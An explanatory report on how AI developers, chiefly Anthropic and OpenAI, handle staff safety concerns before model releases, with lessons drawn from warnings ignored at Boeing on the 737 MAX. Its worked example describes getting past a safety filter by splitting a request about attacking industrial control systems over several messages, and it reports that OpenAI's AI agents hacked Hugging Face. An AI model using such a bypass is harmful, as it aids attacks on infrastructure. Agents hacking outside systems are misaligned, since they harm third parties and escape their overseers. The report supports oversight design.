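# Designing channels for raising safety concerns about AI releases inside developers

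## How staff concerns bear on an AI release

A concern channel is any set route by which staff or outside testers can tell an AI developer that a model, or its release, is unsafe or breaks a commitment the developer has made. It may be an email address, a web form, a phone line or a named executive. Developers such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind mostly decide for themselves when a new model is ready for the public, using evidence that few outsiders see beforehand. Governments can step in after a release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026. Before a launch, the staff and outside testers who ran the tests, and the people who work closely with them, are best placed to object.

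### How a developer decides to release a model

Procedures differ between developers and change often (Anthropic has issued eight versions of its rules since 2023), but the order of events is broadly the same.

Before a release, evaluators give the model tasks to find out whether it could, for instance, help someone build a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Red-teamers try to get past its safeguards as an attacker would. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, the rules it publishes on testing models and on the safeguards they need. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both set capability thresholds above which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

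Staff then write a safety assessment, which is already a step away from the raw evidence because a test result depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic (2026), in its log of changes to the RSP, admits that some tests in the policy's first year left out basic ways of doing this, such as asking many times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had badly understated the models' abilities, and it may well have been right. Still, whoever ran such a test knows that the model may be able to do more than the score shows, and an executive reading a summary may not realize this.

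The assessments now also rely more on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Disagreement from a well-informed colleague adds little when a measurement can answer the question, but it is part of the evidence when the answer depends on judgement.

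An advisory body reads the assessment next. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff body that reviews risks and safeguards and advises leadership. Executives make the decision and can override the advice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove that power. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) oversees the RSP. The reviewers could not work out which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without its executives' agreement.

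A developer's board oversees its executives. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major releases and can delay them. At Anthropic, an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of the board. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out the risks of the models the company has deployed.

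The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it sees fit. But a discretionary pause, unlike one triggered by a threshold, happens only if someone asks for it and someone else agrees, so staff objections now matter more.

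### Who sees a problem first

Evaluators and red-teamers usually meet a dangerous behaviour before anyone else because looking for it is their job. Security staff see other problems, such as a model reaching systems it should not, or a weakness in how the company guards the model. Contractors, who often do the repetitive testing, may notice patterns that a small in-house team misses. Outside testers (people or organisations that test the model by contract or invitation) sometimes have skills the developer lacks. As a reporter with long experience of whistleblowers points out in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, many serious risks could appear before launch, while a company is using a model only internally and only insiders can observe them.

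Ordinary problems can keep this knowledge from the people who approve the release. Each layer of summary drops detail. A contractor may know only one supervisor and not know who signs off. A test may fail too late to be included in the assessment that the advisory body reads.

Some staff also do not know how to object or are reluctant to try. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, interviewed current and former staff and contractors of the leading developers. *AI Companies*, AIWI's open call for developers to publish their policies, reports that a large share of those interviewed neither knew nor understood their employer's reporting system. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected quieter consequences than dismissal for using it. AIWI gives no counts in that document and campaigns for better channels, so these accounts show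 that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Four ways to object

Suppose a tester finds a serious failure on a Thursday, with a weekend ahead and launch set for the following Tuesday. The model's filter should refuse help with attacks on industrial control systems, but it lets a request through whenever a user splits it over four or five messages. The advisory body has already read the written assessment, in which the filter passed.

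She will probably start with **ordinary discussion**, posting the transcript in the team's chat and telling her lead. This is quick, and it may be enough if an engineer patches the filter on Friday, she tests it again on Monday, and somebody corrects the assessment. But nobody has to reply, and the approvers may never hear of the problem. Even widespread discussion can leave no record. After an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned in September 2026, The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) described staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google sharing worries in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some urged top executives to pause. Even a talk with the chief executive is ordinary discussion if nobody writes it down or has to answer.

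A **formal report** goes through the concern channel and has a date and a recipient whose job is to look into it. An employee can report confidentially, so that the recipient knows who she is and limits who else finds out, or anonymously, so that the recipient cannot identify her from the system. If the developer's framework requires a working filter before launch, she can file a noncompliance report, which alleges that the developer has broken its own rules. Otherwise, she has to allege that the release is dangerous, which a channel built only for broken rules may not cover. In early 2026, Anthropic added a step between discussion and a formal report that lets employees ask informally whether something might violate its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

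Five days is very little time to handle a formal report. The Future of Life Institute, drawing on the EU's whistleblowing directive and similar standards, looks for written acknowledgement of a report within seven days and feedback within three months. Those periods are sensible for a complaint about expenses fraud, but here a developer could meet both and still release the model before anyone confirmed receipt. The tester's report can help only if it quickly reaches someone who can order a launch hold, a temporary stop while the company examines the concern.

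**Documented dissent** is for cases where people have heard her concern and disagree with it. For example, her lead may think Friday's patch is good enough, while she doubts that it blocks phrasings other than the exact one she used. She writes a page on what failed, how often, and what result would change her mind. The page goes with the assessment to the people who decide on the release, and they answer it in writing. She accuses nobody of misconduct and accepts that the decision may go against her. This suits disputes over an uncertain risk much better than an investigation does, since there may be no wrongdoing to investigate. It also gets less attention than the other routes. The Future of Life Institute scores developers' reporting policies on 29 items, and none covers whether the company records disagreement with a release decision.

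**External disclosure** means taking the concern to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. In the notice accompanying its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) affirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. It still forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. Transformer's reporter found that whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the press only after both have failed. That sequence can take months, which would be too long for our tester, who has until Tuesday.

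The line between permitted contact with outsiders and a breach of confidence is also in dispute. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate how the company's AI agents came to hack the software firm Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The public evidence does not yet settle who is right, but colleagues considering whether to contact an outside expert will have noticed the dismissals.

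### How the channels arose

Channels for raising AI safety concerns are only a few years old. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic released the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), which made written promises about testing and safeguards. Staff could then report specific failures to keep those promises. In April 2024, OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, which employees can use at any hour to raise concerns anonymously.

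Two months later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for much more in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that developers know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, have only weak duties to share it with governments, and stand to gain financially from avoiding oversight. Employees could share this information, but confidentiality agreements left them free to complain only to the companies whose conduct worried them. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help because it covers reports of illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) make the same point in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

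The signatories asked developers to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by blocking pay that a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise risk concerns with the board, with regulators and with an expert independent organisation.
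3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going to the public. Until then, they claimed the freedom to go public. A company that wants to hear concerns first therefore has to build a process that works. Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at one of the two companies, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, which supports the case for anonymity.

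OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it welcomed rigorous debate and pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. The letter was probably not the only reason, since OpenAI was also criticized that summer for restrictive agreements with its staff.

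More than a year passed before a second developer, Anthropic, published its policy in December 2025. In the meantime, in June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that whistleblower protection was one of the main ways to make AI development more transparent. In September, the governor signed a law that included such protection.

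OpenAI published a new version of its whistleblower policy on 12 January 2026. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* presented it as a response to Anthropic's. Anthropic revised its own policy internally in February, to match a complete rewrite of the RSP, but didn't post the new text until 24 March, so the public version was out of date for at least three weeks.

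### Developers without a published policy

Most large developers have not followed these two. The newest comparison, from the Future of Life Institute, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It scores each developer's policy from 0 to 10, based on what the developer has published or disclosed in a survey.

| Developer | Full policy public? | What the score rests on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of the RSP | The policy | 5.7 |
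| OpenAI | Yes | The policy | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | No | Survey answers | 5.6 |
| Meta | No | Harassment policy and survey answers | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Survey answers from late 2025 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Parent group's code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No | A brief statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | Nothing found | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No | Nothing found | 0.0 |

The scores for Google DeepMind and Meta come close to those of the two developers that publish their whistleblowing policies, but they depend largely on what each company told the Institute about a policy that outsiders cannot read. An earlier edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), noted that neither company had explained why it keeps its policy private. Google's code of conduct does describe ways to raise a concern and promises no retaliation. IBTimes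 UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that in November 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain were protesting a contract clause that bars them for life from criticising the company, and that Google replied that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated internal channels.

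## Boeing's 737 MAX: staff warnings under schedule pressure

A published policy can show how a company receives warnings, but not what it does with them. The record is much fuller for the Boeing 737 MAX because, after two of the aircraft crashed, congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft.

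Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights a faulty sensor misreported the angle at which the wings met the air. New software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, in their new position, made the plane less stable in some conditions. The plane carries two of these sensors, but Boeing let MCAS act on data from only one and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

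The main source on the warnings is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on Boeing. The emails and minutes it reproduces are better evidence than its conclusions, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules. The report covers warnings about several issues. It helps to keep those about MCAS separate, because earlier complaints can seem prophetic after a crash.

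### Warnings about the flight-control software

The FAA delegates much of its checking to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who act for the regulator when they confirm that a design meets its rules. On the 737 MAX, they understood the engineering and could contact the FAA, so they were better placed than almost anyone to stop a dangerous design.

| When | What authorised representatives knew or did | What followed |
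|---|---|---|
| After a 2012 simulator test | Four knew that a test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic | The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | One agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system | The committee has no evidence that he or she told the FAA |
| December 2015 | One asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS dependent on one sensor |
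| 2016 | One doubted that pilots could cope with repeated activation, and raised the effect of faulty sensor data | Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them |
| 2017–2018 | One knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which the alert for disagreeing sensors did not work | He or she did not inform the FAA |

Only the entries for 2015 and 2016 are warnings. In December 2015 an employee emailed colleagues inside Boeing a question that identified the weakness behind both crashes, almost three years before the first. In March 2016 the two senior managers of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's stabiliser at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. In June 2016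 Boeing engineers were still asking what bad sensor data would do and whether pilots could counter repeated MCAS activation. The FAA certified the plane on 8 March 2017.

The commercial reason is clearest in the minutes of the 2013 meeting. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which airlines would have had to pay for. Staff at the meeting feared that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". There is less evidence about why the later questions failed. No executive appears to have knowingly accepted the single-sensor risk to protect the schedule. The question seems to have stayed among engineers, who answered it to their own satisfaction or let it drop.

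The committee accepts that some of these failures to report broke no FAA rule. Boeing believed it had no duty to report the ten-second result, although federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds and Boeing's own hazard assessment treated a reaction time of more than ten seconds as potentially catastrophic. An authorised representative could therefore know about a bad test result and comply with FAA rules without telling anyone outside the company.

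### The rejected airspeed system

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer whom the House report does not name, objected to a different decision, to leave a backup called synthetic airspeed off the MAX. Aircraft measure their speed through small tubes on the nose, which can fail. Synthetic airspeed, which Boeing's 787 has, calculates speed from other data such as GPS readings and the angle of the wings. Some engineers wanted it on the MAX too.

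In February 2013 a technical pilot replied by email that making the system standard would probably jeopardise the programme's directive on pilot training. A year later an internal Boeing paper recommended the system anyway, for both the MAX and the older 737, as one of eight changes to prevent accidents in which crews lose control. Managers still refused. According to an internal complaint reported by The Seattle Times, staff raised the idea three times, and Teal made the final decision because of cost and training. Leverkuhn, who ran the whole programme, told the committee he had not heard of the proposal until it reached the newspapers. If that is right, managers below him repeatedly turned down the safety feature and he never saw the engineers' argument for it.

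Ewbank filed his formal complaint only after the crashes, when the design had been final for years. He wrote that fear of retaliation was high despite official assurances, and that Boeing's culture discouraged criticism of company policy. In a 2020 letter to the Senate, he recalled a manager telling him in 2015 that people would have to die before Boeing changed anything.

The committee thinks synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, because it uses the same sensors as MCAS and stops working when they fail. But it would not have fixed MCAS, and the Ethiopian pilots crashed even though they had diagnosed the fault correctly.

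### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson's warning was about manufacturing. He was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the 737, and had commanded a US Navy squadron. On 9 June 2018 he bypassed several managers and emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. Thirty-eight unfinished planes stood outside the factory. The workers were exhausted, he wrote, and some were skipping established procedures to keep up. He asked Campbell to shut the line temporarily so that workers could finish those planes safely.

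Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but he did not address the request to stop. Pierson had to write again to get a meeting, which took place on 18 July, 39 days after his first email. Pierson testified that Campbell answered the request by saying, "We can't do that. I can't do that" (*Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, 2019). When Pierson said that the military would stop for less, Campbell told him that the military was not a profit-making organisation. There is no published account from Campbell, but the emails support the order of events.

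Campbell promised that day to have the engineering and quality departments check whether factory conditions had created risks that customers should know about. Pierson confirmed the promise in writing, and Campbell replied that he was already acting but named no steps. Pierson retired early on 1 August and left copies of the emails with colleagues, hoping they would follow up. As far as Pierson knows, nobody carried out the check. Boeing had meanwhile raised its target from 47 planes a month to 52, and it built the Lion Air plane at about this time.

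After that plane crashed, Pierson tried again. Boeing's communications office did not put him through to the staff helping the investigators, so on 19 December he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. The general counsel, Michael Luttig, called him in January. Pierson proposed that a team from several departments, with no stake in the programme, examine the factory's quality data and talk to its workers. On 14 February an assistant general counsel told him that Boeing had found no sign of hidden defects in its data. Five days later Pierson wrote to every member of the board, and he says none of them ever replied. The Ethiopian plane crashed 19 days after he wrote to them.

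Muilenburg later told Congress that Boeing had looked into the concerns and added quality checks, and confirmed that it had not changed the production rate. Boeing did not slow the line until April 2019, and when it stopped production in January 2020, it cited deliveries and storage as the reasons.

Pierson may have been right about the factory, but the committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air flight was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before. Pierson points out that it replaced another faulty sensor on a plane only a few months old, and that investigators have not explained why the first one was faulty. His question is fair, but it doesn't connect the factory to the fault in MCAS. Designers of reporting channels can learn from how Boeing handled his report, but they should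 not assume that a better response would have prevented the crashes.

### How the schedule weakened the warnings

Boeing launched the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and managers kept staff aware of the timetable. The room where the programme's leaders held technical reviews had a clock counting down first to the day they powered up the plane and then to its first flight. Leverkuhn called it "an excitement generator". After the first flight in January 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. He also approved the MCAS redesign and, according to the newspaper account, refused synthetic airspeed. Even if the award did not influence him, the arrangement was a bad one, because engineers were bringing objections that might cause delay to a man whom the company rewarded for avoiding it.

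Pierson describes daily factory meetings at which managers questioned junior colleagues about delays in front of a hundred or more of their peers, even when the delay was not their fault. Some work groups asked about pausing the line, but The Seattle Times reported that managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price. The committee estimated Boeing's profit at peak production at $624 million to $780 million a month, based on a credit-rating agency's estimate of $12 million to $15 million per plane, so a month's pause would have delayed roughly that much profit.

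Many objections never became reports. In the spring of 2018, staff working on the MAX's flight simulators complained to each other in emails and instant messages about defects and an impossible timetable. One wrote that he had objected to the plan repeatedly since the first day. Another thought management had failed to see that a delay would cost less than pressing on. Boeing has said that the simulators work properly and that these exchanges date from early in their service. The public saw the messages only in January 2020, after Boeing had given them to Congress.

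Boeing had evidence that its authorised representatives felt this pressure. It surveyed them in November 2016, at the height of the work to certify the MAX. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and four in five of that group had experienced it more than once. They attributed it to heavy workloads, the schedule, and confusion from serving both Boeing and the FAA. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

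The survey is limited because its percentages describe people's perceptions, the published summary omits how many people declined to take part, and the representatives worked on other Boeing aircraft as well as the MAX. When a member of Congress asked Muilenburg about the 39%, he answered that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be true, since staff may know where to send a report and still expect to suffer for sending it, in which case training them on the procedure again would not help.

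Doubts about Boeing's reporting systems persisted years later, after reforms. In February 2024 an expert panel, which the FAA had convened on the orders of Congress, published its review of the company's safety culture. The panel's concerns included anonymity, confusion over which reporting channel to use, and fear of retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised representatives to protect them from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but thought managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

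Boeing also reported that submissions to Speak Up, its internal reporting line, rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 from a year earlier. A panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight that January, and the company was urging staff to come forward. The rise could reflect greater trust, greater alarm, or the publicity, and the total does not show how many reports led to a change.

### What a designer can take from the case

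Pierson reached the general manager, the chief executive, the general counsel and the board, which is further than most employees will ever get. But none of them had to decide by a particular date, and the one who ran the line said he could not stop it. At its planned rate of 52 planes a month, the Renton factory would have built about 67 more in the 39 days before Pierson got his meeting. A concern channel therefore has to lead to someone who can order a launch hold, and the deadline for an answer has to be based on the launch date.

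The person making the decision should not stand to gain from an on-time release. This rule would be hard to apply strictly at a small AI developer, where nearly every senior employee holds shares, but the company can at least keep the decision away from the executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

Someone other than the reporter must be responsible for the follow-up. Campbell promised a quality check, but it depended on Pierson to pursue it, and Pierson left two weeks later. Investigators also need technical skill and some distance from the company's legal defence. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's lawyers handled a question about wiring and overtime while the company faced enormous liability. They may have acted in good faith, but Pierson came to believe they wanted to placate him, and handling a report that way will discourage further reports.

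The history of MCAS supports requiring developers to reopen old concerns when a product changes. An authorised representative asked about single-sensor failure in December 2015, and three months later Boeing made MCAS more powerful, so any reassurance they had received was out of date. A similar problem would arise in an AI release if the team settled a doubt about a safety filter while the model could only answer questions, and nobody revisited it when the company let the model run code.

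When a manager refuses a safety proposal, the refusal and its reason should go in writing to whoever approves the release, as some safety agencies already require for formal dissent. Leverkuhn would then have known about the synthetic airspeed proposal. Staff who act as a check on the company also need an explicit duty to report bad results. Boeing's authorised representatives were allowed to speak to the FAA, but the committee's evidence suggests that permission was not enough.

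The committee started with two crashes and worked back to the people whose warnings had been right. It did not count the mistaken warnings, and a programme of this size must have produced many. If every worry stopped a launch, managers would soon find ways round the channel. The case supports a quick, recorded examination of warnings by someone with the power to stop a launch, rather than an automatic halt.

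### How far the comparison with AI holds

The House committee investigated aircraft, so the lessons for AI are inferences from its evidence. Aviation has at least three protections that AI releases mostly lack. A regulator must certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers. Engineers share definitions of failure, so they agree on what "catastrophic" means and can compare a reaction time with a standard. Pilots and other staff can send reports to a protected national system or to the FAA's hotline.

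All three existed when Boeing's staff raised their warnings, which makes the case more worrying for AI developers. The regulator did not reliably respond to safety concerns. In a draft internal survey of the FAA's safety staff from 2020, 49% of respondents expected that safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why colleagues did not report them. Pierson wrote to the FAA three times after the Ethiopian crash, but the agency interviewed him only after members of Congress publicly pressed it to. AI evaluators usually have no certifying body to appeal to, so they depend more on the company's own channel.

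The missing standards also mean that AI developers have a greater need than Boeing did for a channel that documents dissent. A Boeing engineer could point out that a pilot took ten seconds to respond when the company had assumed four, but an evaluator who thinks a model has become too capable may have only a set of transcripts, which a colleague can read differently.

AI companies also have less time to act on warnings, perhaps only days between a failed test and a launch, and some OpenAI staff have complained that safety testing was squeezed to fit a release date. At Boeing, the first written warning about the single sensor came fifteen months before certification, and the company still lost track of it. However, a short hold should cost an AI developer less than Pierson's pause would have cost Boeing, because the developer has no assembly line to idle or hundreds of parts suppliers waiting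 for orders.

Developers can also act faster after a release than an aircraft maker can. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it within hours, so a warning is still worth sending after release. The company loses this ability once it publishes the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, because nobody can recall the copies.

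## Deciding what counts as a concern and who may raise it

Designers must decide which concerns a channel accepts, and from whom, before choosing recipients or deadlines, because quick access to someone who can delay a launch doesn't help an employee whose concern is outside the channel's scope. Anthropic and OpenAI have made very different choices about this.

### What the two published policies cover

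Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When it came out, AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out that it is explicitly incomplete. Anthropic handles breaches of law, and misconduct unrelated to the RSP, under other policies, which it had not published at the time. For reports about the RSP, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, to investigate promptly, correct what it substantiates, document its findings, and update the board every quarter on all such reports, substantiated or not.

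OpenAI's policy covers far more and has two categories, Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns. OpenAI (2026) defines Misconduct as conduct that breaks a law, regulation or company policy, or that endangers people at work. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that the company's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming or launch processes, insufficient safeguards against known misuse, and risks from new capabilities.

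OpenAI handles the two categories differently. For Misconduct, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. For an AI Safety Concern, the Compliance team consults subject experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or take the matter to more senior people. OpenAI states that this review "is not considered a formal investigation". Its targets of two business days to acknowledge a report and thirty days to give an update appear only in the part of the policy on Misconduct. Someone who raises a safety concern is told when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for this.

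The categories are hard to apply in one case. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an AI Safety Concern, but intentional violations of its policies on developing and testing AI as Misconduct. A skipped test would therefore lead to an investigation if somebody skipped it on purpose, and to a review if they forgot. The person reporting it will rarely know which happened, and finding out is a large part of the purpose of an investigation.

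Still, the safety category is an improvement. OpenAI's earlier policy (2024) treated AI safety as a matter of broken laws or company policies, and referred concerns about launches to the teams responsible for those launches. An employee who thought a launch was dangerous but within the rules would probably have been sent back to the people launching the model. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the old scope confusing and judged that the new category partly fixes the problem.

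### When the framework changes, so does the channel

A noncompliance report is a claim that the developer broke a commitment. If the developer removes the commitment, there is no breach to report, even if the reporting procedure hasn't changed.

This happened at Anthropic on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. Anthropic had previously described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, set out what changed:

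- Anthropic dropped the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.
- It moved its strongest security standard, meant to stop governments stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.
- It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks it covers, without explaining why.
- It replaced a threshold for models that could automate the work of a junior researcher with a much higher one, and stopped promising a written "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of a model past the lower threshold.

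The last change came two weeks after Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. In mid-February, an employee who thought the determination was wrong could have reported that Anthropic owed an affirmative case, but by March Anthropic no longer had that duty. Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so the public got some of the analysis. Anthropic was also adding reporting routes in March, which made it easier for employees to file reports, although there were now fewer required safeguards whose breach they could report.

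The rewrite was not necessarily a mistake. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but later viewed it more favorably. They note that the old RSP already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and that Anthropic has not weakened any safeguard already in place. They also argue that the old thresholds gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Commitments that the company would abandon under pressure add little to a channel for raising concerns.

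Version 3.0 also gave employees new grounds for raising concerns. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described there. These duties are easier to check than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". But they mostly concern procedure and disclosure, so an employee can more readily report that Anthropic has described a risk badly than that the risk is too high. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets targets for better safeguards, gives staff even less basis for a concern, because Anthropic calls the targets public goals rather than hard commitments.

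A release can therefore comply with the RSP and still be dangerous. Under the RSP, Anthropic may release a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risks from competitors' models, but it undertakes to acknowledge when the model poses significant risks in absolute terms. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in that reasoning, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Once they do, an employee who objects that the release is dangerous is alleging something the company has already publicly acknowledged, and there is no breach to investigate.

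Smaller edits to a policy can also change what counts as a breach. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the RSP, published the same day, extended the interval to six months because the short one had led to rushed testing. It also dropped a figure for how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. Both changes may well have been sensible, but a tester who learned that an evaluation had come four months after the last one, or that an attempt to elicit a capability had been half-hearted, could have reported a clear breach in September and at best an arguable one in November.

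The number of people able to spot a problem can shrink too. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, where previously it went to all staff with regular clearance. The others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. But it relies on readers of the full report, who are now fewer, to object if the public version leaves out too much.

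Other developers would have more trouble with a noncompliance channel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's previous RSP scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to establish whether anyone has broken a commitment. The scores depend on judgement and measure what companies wrote down, not what they do, but the written commitments are what matter for a noncompliance channel because reports are judged against them.

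The channel's own policy should list the reportable concerns, including "this release is dangerous" as a separate ground, so that editing the safety framework cannot shorten the list. Investigators should also judge past conduct by the version of the framework in force at the time. Otherwise, a company could excuse a breach by amending the rule afterward.

### Who may report

| Person | Anthropic's RSP policy | OpenAI's policy |
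|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes |
| Board member | Yes | Not listed, except where EU law applies |
| Contractor or agency worker | Unclear to AIWI | Yes, but some should go to their own employer first |
| Outside tester or research partner | Apparently yes, according to AIWI | Only if they provide services to OpenAI |
| Former employee | Not settled by the RSP, which refers to "staff" | Only where EU law requires it |

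OpenAI's definition is broad for people who currently work for it. It includes interns, agents and anyone else providing services, which should cover a paid tester but perhaps not an academic who tests a model by invitation. In a footnote, OpenAI tells agency workers to report to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The footnote belongs to the part on Misconduct, but an agency worker who finds a flaw in a model could easily think it applies to her. Her agency can't fix the flaw, and it may be reluctant to annoy a client by passing on her concern.

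The larger gap is that, outside the EU, OpenAI's policy doesn't mention former staff as people who can report. Most signers of the 2024 open letter had already left their companies, and people who have left have less to lose by speaking. They also know about decisions that the company may still be able to correct.

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave Anthropic and Google 10 out of 10 for the range of people they protect, and OpenAI 3. OpenAI has since revised its policy. Anthropic had not published one at the time, so its score is based on policies that outsiders could not read, and the RSP policy it published a month later may protect a narrower range of people.

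### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google has a public code of conduct and told the Future of Life Institute in its 2025 survey that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Google DeepMind ticked all five kinds of concern on the Institute's list:

- breaches of law
- breaches of the company's safety framework
- credible safety concerns that break no specific policy
- pressure to compromise safety standards
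- misleading statements to outsiders about AI capabilities

That is as broad as any developer claims, but the public cannot tell which of the five are in the code and which are in the internal policies, or how Google words them.

xAI ticked only breaches of law. If its answer is accurate, an xAI employee who reports a dangerous model has no protection under the policy unless the danger is also illegal. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from July of that year, the company gave its reason for keeping the policy private: it applies only to xAI employees. That doesn't explain much, since OpenAI's policy also applies mainly to its own workforce and is on its website.

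In its November 2025 analysis, the Institute gave Meta 5 out of 10 for the range of matters covered, 2 for the range of people covered, and zero on all four items about AI safety. The Institute more than doubled Meta's overall score in 2026, but only employees can check whether the policy now mentions AI safety.

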